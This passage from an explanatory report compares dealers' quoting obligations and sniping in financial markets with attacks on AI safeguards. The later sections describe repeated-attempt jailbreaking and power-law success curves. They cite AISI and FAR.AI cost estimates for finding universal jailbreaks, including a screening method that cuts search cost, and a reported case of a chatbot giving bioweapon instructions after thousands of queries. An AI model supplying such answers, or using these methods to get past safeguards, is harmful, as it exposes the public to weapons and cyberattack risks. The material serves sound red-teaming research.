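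But GAO also reviewed a study by George Benston and Robert Wood, which concluded that dealers had widened their spreads to make up for losses to day traders. The auditors doubted its estimate because nobody can directly observe what each trader knows, and because the study did not separate the effects of day trading from those of rule changes. They also cited NASD's finding that the number of dealers had fallen most in stocks with a lot of SOES trading. They reached no firm conclusion about the effect on spreads.

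Rules introduced in 1997 had a much clearer effect. They made dealers display their customers' priced orders, as well as any better prices they were showing on private trading networks. Spreads narrowed by about a third in the first stocks affected, while dealers still had to accept SOES orders. This suggests that weak competition had widened spreads far more than day traders had. Dealers lost money to day traders, but the losses seem to have been small enough for the market to absorb.

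### What the obligation buys in a crisis

The obligation costs dealers something every day, while its main benefit comes on the few days when they would rather leave. Nasdaq's experience allows a rough comparison. In October 1987, when dealers were free to withdraw from SOES, many did. By October 1989, participation was compulsory and dealers who left were banned for 20 days. When the US stock market fell by 6.9% in one day that month, far fewer dealers withdrew. The SEC credited the new rules and concluded that Nasdaq had worked much more effectively than in 1987.

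The comparison probably overstates what the rules achieved. The Dow Jones index, which tracks large US companies, fell by more than 30% in about a week in 1987, so dealers had much more reason to leave then. The SEC was also judging a rule that it had encouraged NASD to adopt. A further test came on 27 and 28 October 1997, when the market fell by about 7% and then rebounded. Investors entered nearly 172,000 SOES orders on the second day, more than twice the usual number, and the system kept working. By then many dealers were also voluntarily running automatic systems of their own. GAO noted that these systems had not been through a crisis on the scale of 1987, so it was not known whether dealers would keep them running in one.

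A dealer might gain a lot from a very limited right to stop quoting. Wang, Ventre and Polukarov (2025), in *Robust Market Making*, used reinforcement learning to train simulated market makers in markets where an adversary made conditions harder. Earlier simulations had assumed that the market maker always quotes. Here one program could refuse to quote, and another could either refuse or quote on one side only. Occasional refusals improved the programs' returns, their returns relative to risk, or both. Some well-trained programs still quoted 99.9% of the time, enough to meet practically any exchange's minimum.

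That is 99.9% coverage, as this report used the term earlier, and it looks like an excellent bargain, but the researchers measured how well the market maker did, and a high average can hide refusals at the worst moments for customers. A US exchange is open for about 252 days a year. A dealer who quoted without a break on every day except that of a crash would have quoted 99.6% of the time, but would have been absent when small investors most needed someone to trade with. A rule meant to help in a crisis therefore has to specify when a dealer may stop as well as how often.

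### Losses that no spread can cover

Some AI systems could copy the dealers' solution. Suppose a shop lets its chatbot grant refunds of up to $20 without human approval. Some customers will lie, but the shop bears the loss, the limit caps each refund, and slightly higher prices can cover the total. The shop can also see the refunds in its accounts and lower the limit if they become too expensive. It may well do better this way than by making every honest customer wait for a person.

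The calculation changes when the harm falls on someone else. If a language model helps a criminal, the victim may never have used the model and receives none of the money its users pay. Suppose 1 answer in 10 million leads to $100 million of harm. That averages $10 per answer, which a developer could in principle add to the price. But the extra revenue would help the victims only if someone passed it on to them, and a developer who doesn't have to pay for the harm has little financial reason to charge for it.

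The harm also has no limit like the quantity a dealer publishes. A day trader who found a stale price could buy only a fixed number of shares before the dealer changed it, but someone who obtains dangerous instructions from a model can keep, copy and use them even after the developer has fixed the weakness. If people die as a result, later revenue cannot make up for the deaths as it may for a dealer's trading losses.

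The argument about discipline depends on the same condition. Dealers improved their monitoring because they lost money whenever a price went stale. A developer may never learn that its model contributed to a crime, let alone pay for it. Bad publicity and lawsuits can supply some of the missing pressure, and stricter liability could add more. Even then, the developer would pay only for harm that someone can trace to the model.

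## The view that the rules of timing should change: the evidence on sniping

Dealers can cover their losses with a wider spread, but how much they lose depends partly on the order in which an exchange handles messages. Some economists therefore want to keep firm quotes but change the timing rules, mainly to stop traders from profiting by *sniping*, which means trading against a stale quote before its owner can cancel it. Nasdaq's day traders did this by hand in the 1990s, and computer programs now do it in millionths of a second.

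### How public news becomes a loss

Most modern exchanges run a *continuous limit order book*. Traders can post, accept or cancel a quote at any instant, and the exchange processes their messages one at a time, in order of arrival. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) argues that this rule leads to sniping even when all traders have the same information. In Glosten and Milgrom's older explanation of the spread, by contrast, the dealer loses to better-informed customers.

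Suppose *N* equally fast firms trade a share and one of them has posted a quote. News changes the share's value, and all the firms see it at the same instant. The quoting firm sends a message to cancel, while the other *N* − 1 firms send orders to trade at the old price. Only the first message to arrive matters, and each has the same chance of being first. With ten firms, one of the snipers beats the quoting firm nine times in ten.

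Budish (2023), in *The Case for Frequent Batch Auctions*, gives the equation that determines the spread. Let *h* be half the spread, and suppose that each minute brings *a* trades by ordinary investors and *b* jumps in the share's value, each of size *J*. A sniper who wins a race gains *J* − *h*, because it still pays the half-spread. The two ways for a firm to make money then yield, per minute:

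- quoting: *ah* − *b* × (*N* − 1)/*N* × (*J* − *h*)
- sniping: *b* × 1/*N* × (*J* − *h*)

Any firm can switch from one to the other, so competition pushes the half-spread to the level at which both pay the same. Setting them equal gives

*ah* = *b*(*J* − *h*)

The left side is the quoting firm's income from investors, and the right side is what it would lose if snipers won every race. If jumps vary in size, only those larger than *h* attract snipers, so the right side becomes *b* × Pr(*J* > *h*) × E[*J* − *h* | *J* > *h*].

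With ten equally fast firms, 9 investor trades a minute and one 10-pence jump a minute, the equation becomes 9*h* = 10 − *h*, so the half-spread is 1 penny.

| Firm | Income from investors, per minute | Gain or loss from races, per minute | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast firm that quotes | 9p | −8.1p (loses 9p in nine races out of ten) | 0.9p |
| Fast firm that snipes | 0p | 0.9p (wins 9p in one race out of ten) | 0.9p |
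| Slow firm that quotes | 9p | −9p (loses every race) | 0p |

At a half-spread of 2 pence, a firm would earn 10.8 pence a minute by quoting and only 0.8 by sniping, so firms would undercut one another until the half-spread returned to 1 penny. The slow firm in the last row loses every race but still breaks even if it spends nothing on speed.

Extra competition does not help investors in this model, because *N* drops out of the equation. With a hundred fast firms, the half-spread would still be 1 penny and each firm would earn 0.09 pence a minute. Investors also gain nothing if every firm gets faster, because the quoting firm's chance of winning stays the same. But each firm still wants to be faster than the rest, and if new firms can enter freely, their combined spending on speed rises until it equals the 9 pence a minute that investors pay. In 2010 Spread Networks finished a cable between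 New York and Chicago that cost about $300 million and cut a message's round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13, but microwave links soon made it obsolete.

Sniping also makes large trades expensive. A sniper takes every share on offer at a stale price, but few investors want many shares. If only 3 of the 9 investors in the example want a second share, the quoting firm has to charge a half-spread of 2.5 pence on it, because 3 × 2.5 = 10 − 2.5.

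An earlier version of *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2013) tested the idea on two investments that follow the S&P 500 index of American shares, a futures contract in Chicago and a fund in New York. When one price jumped, the other was briefly out of date, and a fast trader could profit by trading at the old price. The paper counted about a thousand such opportunities a day, worth around $75 million a year in total. Between 2005 and 2011 their median duration fell from 97 milliseconds to 7, but the median profit per unit traded stayed at about 0.08 index points. As the model predicts, firms became much faster but did not compete the profit away.

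### Measuring races that last microseconds

That estimate covers a single pair of investments. Measuring sniping across a whole market is harder because ordinary market data leave out failed messages, such as an order that reaches a stale quote too late or a cancellation that arrives after the trade. Researchers need these messages to tell a race from a normal trade.

Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, solved this with data that the UK's financial regulator required the London Stock Exchange to hand over. The data contained all of the roughly 2.2 billion messages, successful or not, about FTSE 350 shares over nine weeks in autumn 2015. The researchers counted a race when at least two participants tried to act on the same share, at the same price and on the same side of the market, at almost the same time, and at least one succeeded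 and one failed.

The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). The margins were so small that in about 4% of races the winning message reached the exchange after the losing one, and won only because of random delays inside the exchange's computers. Races made up about 22% of trading volume in FTSE 100 shares, and 44% under the broadest definition of a race.

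The average race was worth about £2, and in roughly a fifth of races the winner had lost money when profits were measured one second later. But winners' profits added up to 0.42 basis points (hundredths of one per cent) of the value of all trading. Averaged over only the trades outside races, where the cost of sniping ultimately falls, this is 0.53 basis points, or 53 pence on a £10,000 trade. The effective spread averaged just over 3 basis points, so Aquilina and colleagues calculate that eliminating sniping could cut investors' cost of trading by 17%.

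They also report that price movements against quoting firms in races amount to about a third of the effective spread. The possible saving is smaller because a quoting firm still collects its half-spread when a sniper trades with it.

The worked example attributes the whole spread to sniping, and these figures show how much that leaves out. Real quoting firms also lose to traders with private information and have other costs to cover. But the slow quoting firm in the example does seem to exist. The six firms most active in races did 80% of the sniping but supplied only 42% of the quotes that snipers hit, so other firms supplied more than half.

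The method identifies races by their pattern, without observing the news that set them off, so the totals depend on how close together messages must be to count as a race. The main estimate, extrapolated to stock markets worldwide, is about $5 billion a year, and other definitions of a race give estimates from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion.

In the United States, Bartlett and McCrary (2016), in *How Rigged Are Stock Markets?*, found much less. American exchanges send their best prices to a public feed that combines them, and fast firms pay for direct feeds that arrive sooner. Bartlett and McCrary examined the 30 shares in the Dow Jones index over 11 months from mid-2015. The public feed recorded price updates 1.13 milliseconds late on average, and about 97% of trades took place when the public and direct prices agreed. In the rest, they found almost no sign of fast traders picking off stale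 quotes, contrary to a popular account that these firms systematically exploited anyone relying on the slower feed. Firms whose quotes traded at the public price lost only $11 million because of the delay on more than $4 trillion of trades, or less than 0.03 basis points.

The two findings are compatible. Bartlett and McCrary measured one cause of stale quotes, a slow public feed, and caution that their results do not rule out other kinds of sniping. The firms racing in London can lose by a few microseconds even with the best data. The American result does rule out the idea that anyone with slower information is bound to lose a lot.

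### Quotes that nobody can cancel

The extreme case of a dealer that never tries to cancel its quotes is an *automated market maker*, a program on a blockchain that trades two assets from a shared pool. Investors deposit the assets and receive a share of the trading fees. The program sets its price by a fixed formula, accepts every trade that fits the formula, and changes its price only when someone trades. An *arbitrageur*, someone who profits from price differences between markets, can therefore always trade at the old price after news arrives.

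The best-known formula keeps the product of the two quantities in the pool constant. Suppose a pool holds $200,000 and 100 units of ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, so its price is $2,000 per ether. The price on other exchanges then jumps to $2,420. An arbitrageur can pay the pool $20,000 for about 9.09 ether, which leaves the pool with $220,000 and about 90.91 ether and raises its price to $2,420. The ether is worth $22,000 elsewhere, so the arbitrageur makes $2,000.

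*Automated Market Making and Loss-Versus-Rebalancing* (Milionis, Moallemi and colleagues, 2022) measures the loss by comparing the pool with an imaginary investor who makes the same trades at the price on other exchanges. This separates losses to arbitrageurs from gains and losses on holding ether. If the price falls back to $2,000, another arbitrageur sells the 9.09 ether back to the pool for $20,000, although it is now worth only about $18,180. The pool again holds what it started with and appears to have lost nothing. But the imaginary investor sold at $2,420, bought back at $2,000 and is about $3,820 better off than the pool.

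If the price *P* moves continuously with volatility *σ*, and *V*(*P*) is the value of the pool at that price, the pool loses money to arbitrageurs at the rate

½ × *σ*² × *P*² × |*V*″(*P*)|

The second derivative *V*″ measures how quickly the pool's holdings change as the price moves, and therefore how much it trades at slightly stale prices. With the constant-product formula, *V* is proportional to the square root of *P*, and the loss simplifies to *σ*²/8 times the pool's value. *Partially Active Automated Market Makers* (2026) gives a more general formula for the loss that covers pools that weight the two assets unequally.

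At a daily volatility of 5%, a $400,000 pool loses about 0.03% of its value a day, which is $125 a day or roughly $45,600 a year. If volatility doubles, the loss quadruples. A trading fee of 0.3% would cover the $125 daily loss if ordinary customers traded about $42,000 a day. A pool that never cancels can therefore still be a good investment, just as the slow quoting firm can break even.

The formula assumes that arbitrageurs pay no fees and can trade at any instant. Real fees make small price differences unprofitable to exploit, so arbitrageurs earn less than the formula predicts. They also pay some of their profit to whoever orders the transactions on the blockchain, to have their trades processed first.

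The loss is also hard to spot in a pool's accounts. In the ether-dollar pool that Milionis and colleagues studied, more than 99.99% of the variation in investors' returns came from movements in the price of ether. These much larger swings hid the losses to arbitrageurs, which were not necessarily small.

More recent data show the expected pattern. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (Adadurov, Airapetian and colleagues, 2026) compared four ether-dollar pools with a large conventional exchange between June and August 2026. When the market was trending, pool customers who traded with the trend paid an effective spread 11.1 basis points lower than those who traded against it. The difference had the same sign in all four pools.

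Arbitrageurs profit at the pool's expense, but their trades also bring its price up to date. *Uniform-Loss Automated Market Making for Prediction Markets* (2026) points out that one can view the pool's loss as a subsidy for correcting prices.

### Trading in batches

Budish and colleagues want exchanges to replace continuous trading with *frequent batch auctions*. An exchange would collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, then match them all at once at a single price. Firms could cancel or change their quotes until the interval ended.

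Under this rule, a small speed advantage is seldom useful. If one firm is 1 millisecond faster than another and auctions take place every second, the difference matters only for news that arrives in a particular 1-millisecond window before each auction. That is a thousandth of all news, whereas under continuous trading the difference matters for all of it. With auctions every tenth of a second, the share is a hundredth.

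Batching also protects a slow firm that fails to cancel in time. Suppose the firm is still offering a share at £10.01 when news raises its value to £10.11. Under continuous trading, the first sniper gets the share for £10.01. In an auction, being first no longer helps, so snipers have to outbid one another, which pushes the price towards £10.11. In the model with equally fast firms, sniping disappears and the half-spread falls from 1 penny to zero.

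That result assumes that every firm sees the news at once. In *Discrete or continuous trading?*, Haas and Zoican (2016) assume instead that each firm notices it after a random delay, and find that batching can then widen spreads. A stale quote is most vulnerable when exactly one rival notices the news before the auction, because that rival faces no competing bids. If nine rivals each have a 1% chance of noticing in time, the chance that exactly one does is about 8%. At 10% it rises to 39%, and at 90% it is almost zero, because several rivals will almost certainly notice and bid against one another. Longer intervals give each rival more time to notice, so the danger is greatest for intervals of medium length.

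Haas and Zoican's auctions also attract too many quotes. Under continuous trading, earlier quotes at the same price trade first, so a firm that would be at the back of the queue has little reason to join. In their auction, all firms offering the best price share the customers equally. If customers want two shares and ten firms each offer one, each firm sells a fifth of a share on average but risks a sniper taking the whole share. Firms have to charge a wider spread to make up for this.

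How much this matters depends on how quickly firms react compared with the time between auctions. Firms that race over microseconds would nearly all notice news within a tenth of a second, and Haas and Zoican's model then approaches that of Budish and colleagues. Haas and Zoican's warning applies more to a market where firms' reaction times are about as long as the auction interval.

In *Frequent Batch Auctions and Informed Trading*, Eibelshäuser and Smetak (2022) raise a different problem, which comes from customers with private information. Suppose each buy order signals that a share is worth $1 more, so a share is worth $1 if one order arrives and $2 if two do, and both cases are equally likely. A dealer with two shares to sell would break even by asking $1 for the first and $2 for the second. In a sealed auction, it can instead ask $1.50 for the first and make 50 cents whenever a single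 order arrives.

Competition does not remove this profit. If a rival offers one share at $1.40, it gains 40 cents when one order arrives. When two arrive, the rival's share and the dealer's first share both sell at $1.50 but are worth $2 each, so the rival loses 50 cents. On average it loses 5 cents, so it has no reason to undercut. A dealer in a continuous market avoids this uncertainty because it sees the first order before it sells the second share.

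Eibelshäuser and Smetak conclude that continuous trading can be cheaper for investors when trading is heavy and private information is common, while batching is better when most news is public. As a remedy, they propose letting traders make their quotes depend on how far demand exceeds supply in the auction. In their model, this removes the extra profit and gives investors the lowest possible costs.

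In *A Laboratory Test of Flow Trading*, Friedman, Li and López Vargas (2026) compared continuous trading with a format in which orders trade gradually over time. The gradual format made prices less volatile and improved liquidity, while trading volume and efficiency were similar. Their market was very simple, with one asset whose value differed between participants, so the experiment did not test how well the format handles news that changes the asset's value for everyone.

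### Taiwan's switch to continuous trading

The best evidence from a real market comes from the Taiwan Stock Exchange, which made the opposite change. It used to hold an auction about every five seconds. According to The Taiwan Monthly's *Continuous trading was launched in the Taiwan capital market* (2024), it switched to continuous trading on 23 March 2020, keeping auctions only for the start and end of the day. If the theory is right, sniping should have increased after the switch.

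*On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) compares the 100 largest Taiwanese shares with similar shares in South Korea, which had no such change. The comparison was important because Taiwan's switch came just as the Covid-19 pandemic was disrupting markets everywhere. The paper also leaves out the worst months, comparing November 2019 to January 2020 with May to July 2020.

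| Measure | Estimated effect of continuous trading |
|---|---|
| Price impact: how far prices move against dealers after a trade | +36.4% |
| Realised spread: what remains for dealers' other costs and profit | −10.9% |
| Effective spread: what investors pay, the sum of the two above | +5.1% |
| Quoted spread | +13.3% |

Budish and colleagues would predict the rise in price impact, which was largest in the most heavily traded shares. In the least traded shares, the fall in the realised spread offset this rise, so investors' costs did not change.

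The increase in investors' total cost is less certain. The estimates for its two components come from separate regressions, and the changes roughly cancel when the percentages are converted into basis points. In the simple averages for Taiwan, price impact rose from 4.66 to 8.43 basis points and the realised spread fell from 17.73 to 15.07, a net rise of about 1.1, but these averages are not adjusted for the pandemic. Eibelshäuser and Smetak cite another study of the switch, by Riccò and Wang, which also found lower spreads under batch auctions.

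Citadel Securities' *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) draws the opposite conclusion from the same event. It reports that the number of shares on offer at the five best prices rose from about 600,000 to 1.3 million, and that volatility fell by 18% relative to Hong Kong. Citadel Securities is a large market maker that trades on continuous exchanges, so it has an interest in the answer.

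Citadel Securities' evidence on costs is weak. It had no quoted spreads for the auction period, so it used price movements over two minutes instead. Taiwan's volatility fell by only about 5.5%, and the rest of the 18% difference comes from a rise in Hong Kong's volatility. The evidence on shares offered is stronger, because Hong Kong showed no similar increase. Indriawan and colleagues found a slight fall in the number of shares offered at the best price, but they did not examine prices further away, where Citadel Securities found the largest gains. Large investors, who often have to trade beyond the best price, may have benefited even if smaller ones paid more.

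Taiwan also introduced new order types on the same day, including orders to trade immediately at the best available price, so neither team could isolate the effect of batching. But Indriawan and colleagues measured trading costs more directly and had the better comparison, so their evidence that continuous trading increases dealers' losses deserves more weight.

Few exchanges have adopted batching despite the theory and evidence in its favour, and money may be part of the reason. Trading volume rose in Taiwan after the switch, and exchanges earn more when volume is higher. *On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (University of Technology Sydney, 2022), which summarises a later version of the study, reports that the market lost some ordinary trading but gained more trading from sniping than it lost. Budish adds that American exchanges earn more than $1 billion a year by selling fast connections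 and data, which would be worth much less if a tiny speed advantage rarely mattered.

### Delaying orders and letting dealers look again

An exchange can also keep continuous trading but delay orders that would trade against a quote, while letting cancellations through at once. Delaying all messages equally would not help a dealer trying to cancel, because the messages would still arrive in the same order.

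In London, a delay of 3 milliseconds would be at least 300 times the usual winning margin of 5 to 10 microseconds. If a delay always gave the dealer time to cancel, sniping on public news would stop, and the half-spread in the ten-firm example would fall to zero. A slow dealer would benefit too, as long as it could react within the delay.

The drawback of a delay is that quotes become less firm. An investor who tries to buy at several exchanges at once may find that a dealer has seen the first purchase and withdrawn its quote before the delayed order arrives. Traders with private information may also avoid the delay by trading elsewhere. Adadurov and colleagues cite a model by Brolley and Cimon in which informed trading concentrates on the exchange without a delay, so protecting dealers on one exchange leaves dealers on another worse off. Several exchanges, including Cboe EDGA and the London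 Metal Exchange, had proposed delays by 2019, but Aquilina and colleagues found that regulators did not broadly agree on what to do.

*Last look* gives the dealer even more protection. After receiving an order, the dealer has a moment to accept or reject it, much as two of the proposals for Nasdaq would have allowed. A dealer that sees a 10-pence jump rejects the snipers' orders.

But last look also gives the dealer an option at the customer's expense. Suppose an ordinary customer agrees to buy at £10.01. If the price rises by 2 pence while the dealer is deciding, the dealer can refuse, and the customer has to pay about £10.03. If the price falls by 2 pence, the dealer accepts, and the customer pays £10.01 for something now available at £9.99. The customer bears the risk whichever way the price moves, although the posted spread may look narrower.

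A fairer dealer would reject only orders from snipers. Adadurov and colleagues calculate how good it would have to be at recognising them to do as well as a dealer that updates its price more often. Blockchain pools on Ethereum can leave a price unchanged for about twelve seconds, and the pools themselves must accept every order. Adadurov and colleagues therefore compare a dealer that updates every twelve seconds and can decline orders with one that updates every second and cannot. When snipers are rare, the slower dealer has to reject the following share of their orders to charge the same spread:

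1 − (average price move over one second) / (average price move over twelve seconds)

In their data from 2026, the average price move over one second was 15.5% of the average over twelve, so the slower dealer would have to stop 84.5% of snipers' orders. If price moves followed a bell curve, the ratio would be 1/√12 and the required share would be 71.1%. Real prices did not change in 73% of seconds and then jumped, which makes long exposure more dangerous. In the extreme case, where jumps were so rare that two never fell within the same twelve seconds, a twelve-second quote would face twelve times as many jumps as a one-second quote, and the dealer would have to stop 11/12 of snipers' orders, or about 92%.

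Even 84.5% is a demanding standard, because the calculation assumes that the dealer never turns away an honest customer and that checking orders is free. Faster updating therefore looks like the more dependable protection in this market. But it would also expose dealers to many more attacks, although each would have less time to become profitable. In earlier simulations, Adadurov and colleagues found that trading every second instead of every twelve seconds would increase arbitrage trades by 535%.

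Declining snipers' orders can also shift losses onto others. When a dealer keeps the customers it recognises as harmless, snipers make up a larger share of the customers left for everyone else. Dealers or pools that must accept every order then have to charge their remaining customers more.

### Why patience matters more than speed for AI systems

Speed matters to snipers because the opportunity soon disappears, either when the first sniper takes it or when the dealer cancels the quote. By 2011 the median price mismatch between the S&P 500 fund and the futures contract lasted 7 milliseconds. An attacker looking for a flaw in an AI system is usually under no such pressure, because the flaw will probably still be there tomorrow and another attacker who finds it does not use it up. KataGo, for example, kept losing to variations on the ring trick after repeated attempts to fix the flaw.

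A rule that removes the advantage of being a millisecond faster would therefore do little to stop such an attacker, because someone who spends 30 days searching for a flaw would hardly notice waiting one more second for the answer that reveals it.

AI developers are also in a different position from dealers. When news arrives, a dealer knows which of its prices are wrong and roughly what the new ones should be, so it only has to change them in time. A developer gets no announcement that its model has a particular flaw, so extra time helps only if the developer has some way to look for one. In markets, a successful attack also helps to remove the error. An arbitrageur who trades with a stale pool brings its price up to date, but someone who gets past a model's safeguards leaves the model unchanged and can repeat the attack.

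The closest thing to a market race comes when someone publishes a working attack on a model. Attackers and the developer learn of it at about the same time, and attackers can use it until the developer fixes it. A fix can take days or longer, so a delay of a few milliseconds, or even a few seconds, would not give the developer enough time.

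## What further attempts gain the attacker

Skilled attackers have found a way past nearly every safeguard they have seriously tested, and researchers disagree about what robustness means if a break always exists. It could mean having no breaks, or making them expensive to find. Nasr and colleagues lean towards the first definition. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research institute FAR.AI, uses the second, on the premise that every leading model "has a price to break".

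Setting such a price requires knowing how much the attacker gains from each further attempt. That gain depends largely on how much the targets differ.

### Easy targets break first

A target is a harmful request that an attacker wants answered. If each attempt on a target succeeds with probability *p*, regardless of how earlier attempts turned out, the chance that *k* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*. When *p* is 0.5 for every target, ten attempts all fail for 1 target in 1,024, or 0.1%.

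Now suppose that *p* varies across targets, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first attempt still succeeds half the time. But the share of targets that survive *k* attempts is now the average of (1 − *p*)^*k* over all values of *p*, which is 1/(*k* + 1). After ten attempts, 1 in 11 targets (9%) survives. The last column below shows a spread with more hard targets, in which the number of targets near each value of *p* is proportional to 1/√*p*.

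| Attempts per target | Left if *p* is always 0.5 | Left if *p* is spread evenly | Left if hard targets are more common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 67% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9% | 27% |
| 100 | practically none | 1% | 9% |
| 1,000 | practically none | 0.1% | 3% |

The attacker's returns fall with further attempts because the early ones use up the easy targets, even though the chance of success on any single target stays the same. If those chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a target that has survived *k* attempts falls to the next one with an average probability of 1/(*k* + 2), which is 8% after ten failures and 1% after a hundred. An attacker who would be happy with any of a hundred answers therefore does much better than one who needs a particular answer.

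### Where the power law comes from

Researchers who attacked chatbots repeatedly had noticed that the average failure rate falls as a power law, meaning that every tenfold increase in attempts divides it by about the same number. This was puzzling because failure on a single target should fall exponentially, as in the second column of the table. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, showed that failure does fall exponentially on each target, and that the average follows a power law because targets vary.

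Their theorem concerns targets whose *p* is close to zero. If the density of targets there is approximately *C* × *p*^(*b* − 1), then for large *k* the average failure rate is approximately

*C* × Γ(*b*) × *k*^(−*b*)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. (Strictly, the formula gives minus the logarithm of the success rate, which is almost the same thing once failures are rare.) They also prove the converse under mild conditions, so a power law in the average implies a matching supply of very hard targets. For an even spread, *b* is 1, and halving the number of surviving targets takes twice as many attempts. It takes four times as many when *b* is 0.5 and about ten times as many when *b* is 0.3.

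Schaeffer and colleagues checked this against existing data on 159 harmful requests to several models. The failure rate on each request fell exponentially with the number of attempts, and the average failure rate across requests followed a power law for every model except Meta's Llama 3 8B, where it fell faster than any power law. All 159 requests had succeeded against that model within the permitted number of attempts, so there were no very hard requests to slow the decline.

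A power law never levels off, although its gains become very slow. If the model would never answer some requests, the curve would flatten at their share of the total, but an experiment can hardly distinguish those requests from very hard ones. After 1,000 failures in a row on one target, a tester can be 95% confident only that *p*, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is below about 0.3%.

The mathematics also assumes that each attempt is independent of the last. An attacker who learns from failures can raise *p*, so the curves probably understate what a determined attacker gains. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes government testers who asked a chatbot for instructions for a biological weapon. The chatbot refused at first, but gave detailed instructions after their software sent it thousands of queries.

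### Forecasting failures that a test is too small to show

Developers test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries before release, but users will send it billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small test to estimate how bad the worst query in a much larger set will be. They measure *p*, the probability that the model answers a query instead of refusing it, for each test query. A model that almost always refuses a query still has some small *p*, which they can measure even if no harmful answer appears.

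One study found that if only 1 query in *n* has a probability of success of at least *p*, −log *p* tends to fall as a power law in *n*. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the top 1 in 100 reach a probability of 0.01% and the top 1 in 1,000 reaches 0.1%. Then −log *p* falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If it falls by another quarter with each tenfold increase in queries, the most dangerous of 10,000 queries will succeed about 0.6% of the time, and the most dangerous of 100,000 about 2%. This example uses two points, but the study's method fits a line to the ten most dangerous queries in the test.

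Jones and colleagues tried this on Anthropic's Claude models, with simulated requests for information about 19 dangerous substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among up to 90,000, and came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The other forecasts could miss by much more, since the average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50. A forecast that is too low gives a developer false confidence. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the test queries.

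Most of these forecasts were of the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which is easier to compute than the probability of any useful answer. In a smaller experiment, in which whole replies were checked for useful information, the method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether at least one query would succeed more than half the time.

All the forecasts assume that future queries resemble the test queries, so they suit a developer who wants to know what a very large number of unsophisticated attempts will achieve. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who change their queries in response to the model.

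### Hours of expert work

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long its experts take to find a *universal jailbreak*, one attack that works on most harmful requests in a domain. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. For requests about biological weapons, the experts needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for the first system and more than 7 hours for the second. The government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as a roughly 40-fold improvement.

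The comparison is encouraging, but it covers only two systems, and AISI's expert broke the first with an attack that was already public but had to invent one for the second. The gap might have been much smaller if nobody had published the first attack. Davies, who leads AISI's red team, which attacks models to test them, calls time "a pretty rough metric" in *State of Jailbreaks*.

In May 2026 The New York Times reported that the team had recently got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours. The earlier seven-hour result was for biology, and nobody has shown that times are comparable across the two domains, so the shorter time doesn't mean that safeguards had weakened. By its December report, AISI had still found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, and the jailbreaks drew out answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

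AISI attributes the progress to companies' investment in defences, including real-time filters such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. General improvement in the models explains little of it. In a public attack competition, models' scores on a standard science test accounted for only about 10% of the variation in their robustness.

### Dollars spent on a search

FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) estimated the cost of searching for jailbreaks. In July 2026 it tested four models with 1,500 candidate jailbreaks, all combinations of known techniques. A program assembled 1,000 of them at random, and an experienced attacker designed the other 500.

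The requests came from five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. Each candidate was first tried on 8 requests per domain. If it worked on at least half of the requests in a domain, it was tried on 24 more from that domain, and if it again worked on half, it was tried on the full set of 72. A candidate counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the full set in one domain.

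| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Among 500 expert candidates | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI's Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |

The expert's candidates were far more likely to work than the random ones. The success rate rose from 6% to 77% against Grok 4.5 and from 2% to 46% against Gemini 3.1 Pro, even though the expert had not tailored the candidates to either model. Expertise mostly strengthened attacks on models that random search could already break. The expert's candidates did not break either of the two models that had withstood random search.

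The prices in the table divide total spending by the number of jailbreaks found. But an attacker needs only one, and has to check that it is reliable. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimate

cost ≈ price per query × candidates tried × queries per candidate

Suppose that a query costs 10 cents, that 1 candidate in 50 is a universal jailbreak and that 1 in 10 passes a quick screen of 8 queries. Confirming that a candidate clears the 75% bar takes 103 queries in their calculation. An attacker who screens first runs the remaining 95 queries only on candidates that pass, for an average of 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 queries per candidate. Finding one jailbreak then takes 875 queries and costs $87.50, compared with 5,150 queries and $515 if every candidate gets the full test. The full method also raises the cost when the successful candidates are close copies of one another, because they represent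 fewer separate weaknesses.

Under this method, breaking Grok 4.5 in a single domain costs $102 to $206 with screening and $719 to $954 without it, excluding biology, where no candidate succeeded. Breaking Gemini 3.1 Pro costs $307 to $581 with screening and $1,900 to $6,200 without it. The method changes how the domains rank by cost but not how the models rank. Cyberattacks are Grok 4.5's cheapest domain by simple average, at $24, but the most expensive of its four broken domains by the other two methods.

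The $14,000 is a statistical lower bound. If none of 1,000 random candidates works, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 would, so a random search would have to try more than 300 on average to find one that works. The bound is the same for every case without a success, so it cannot show whether Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is stronger.

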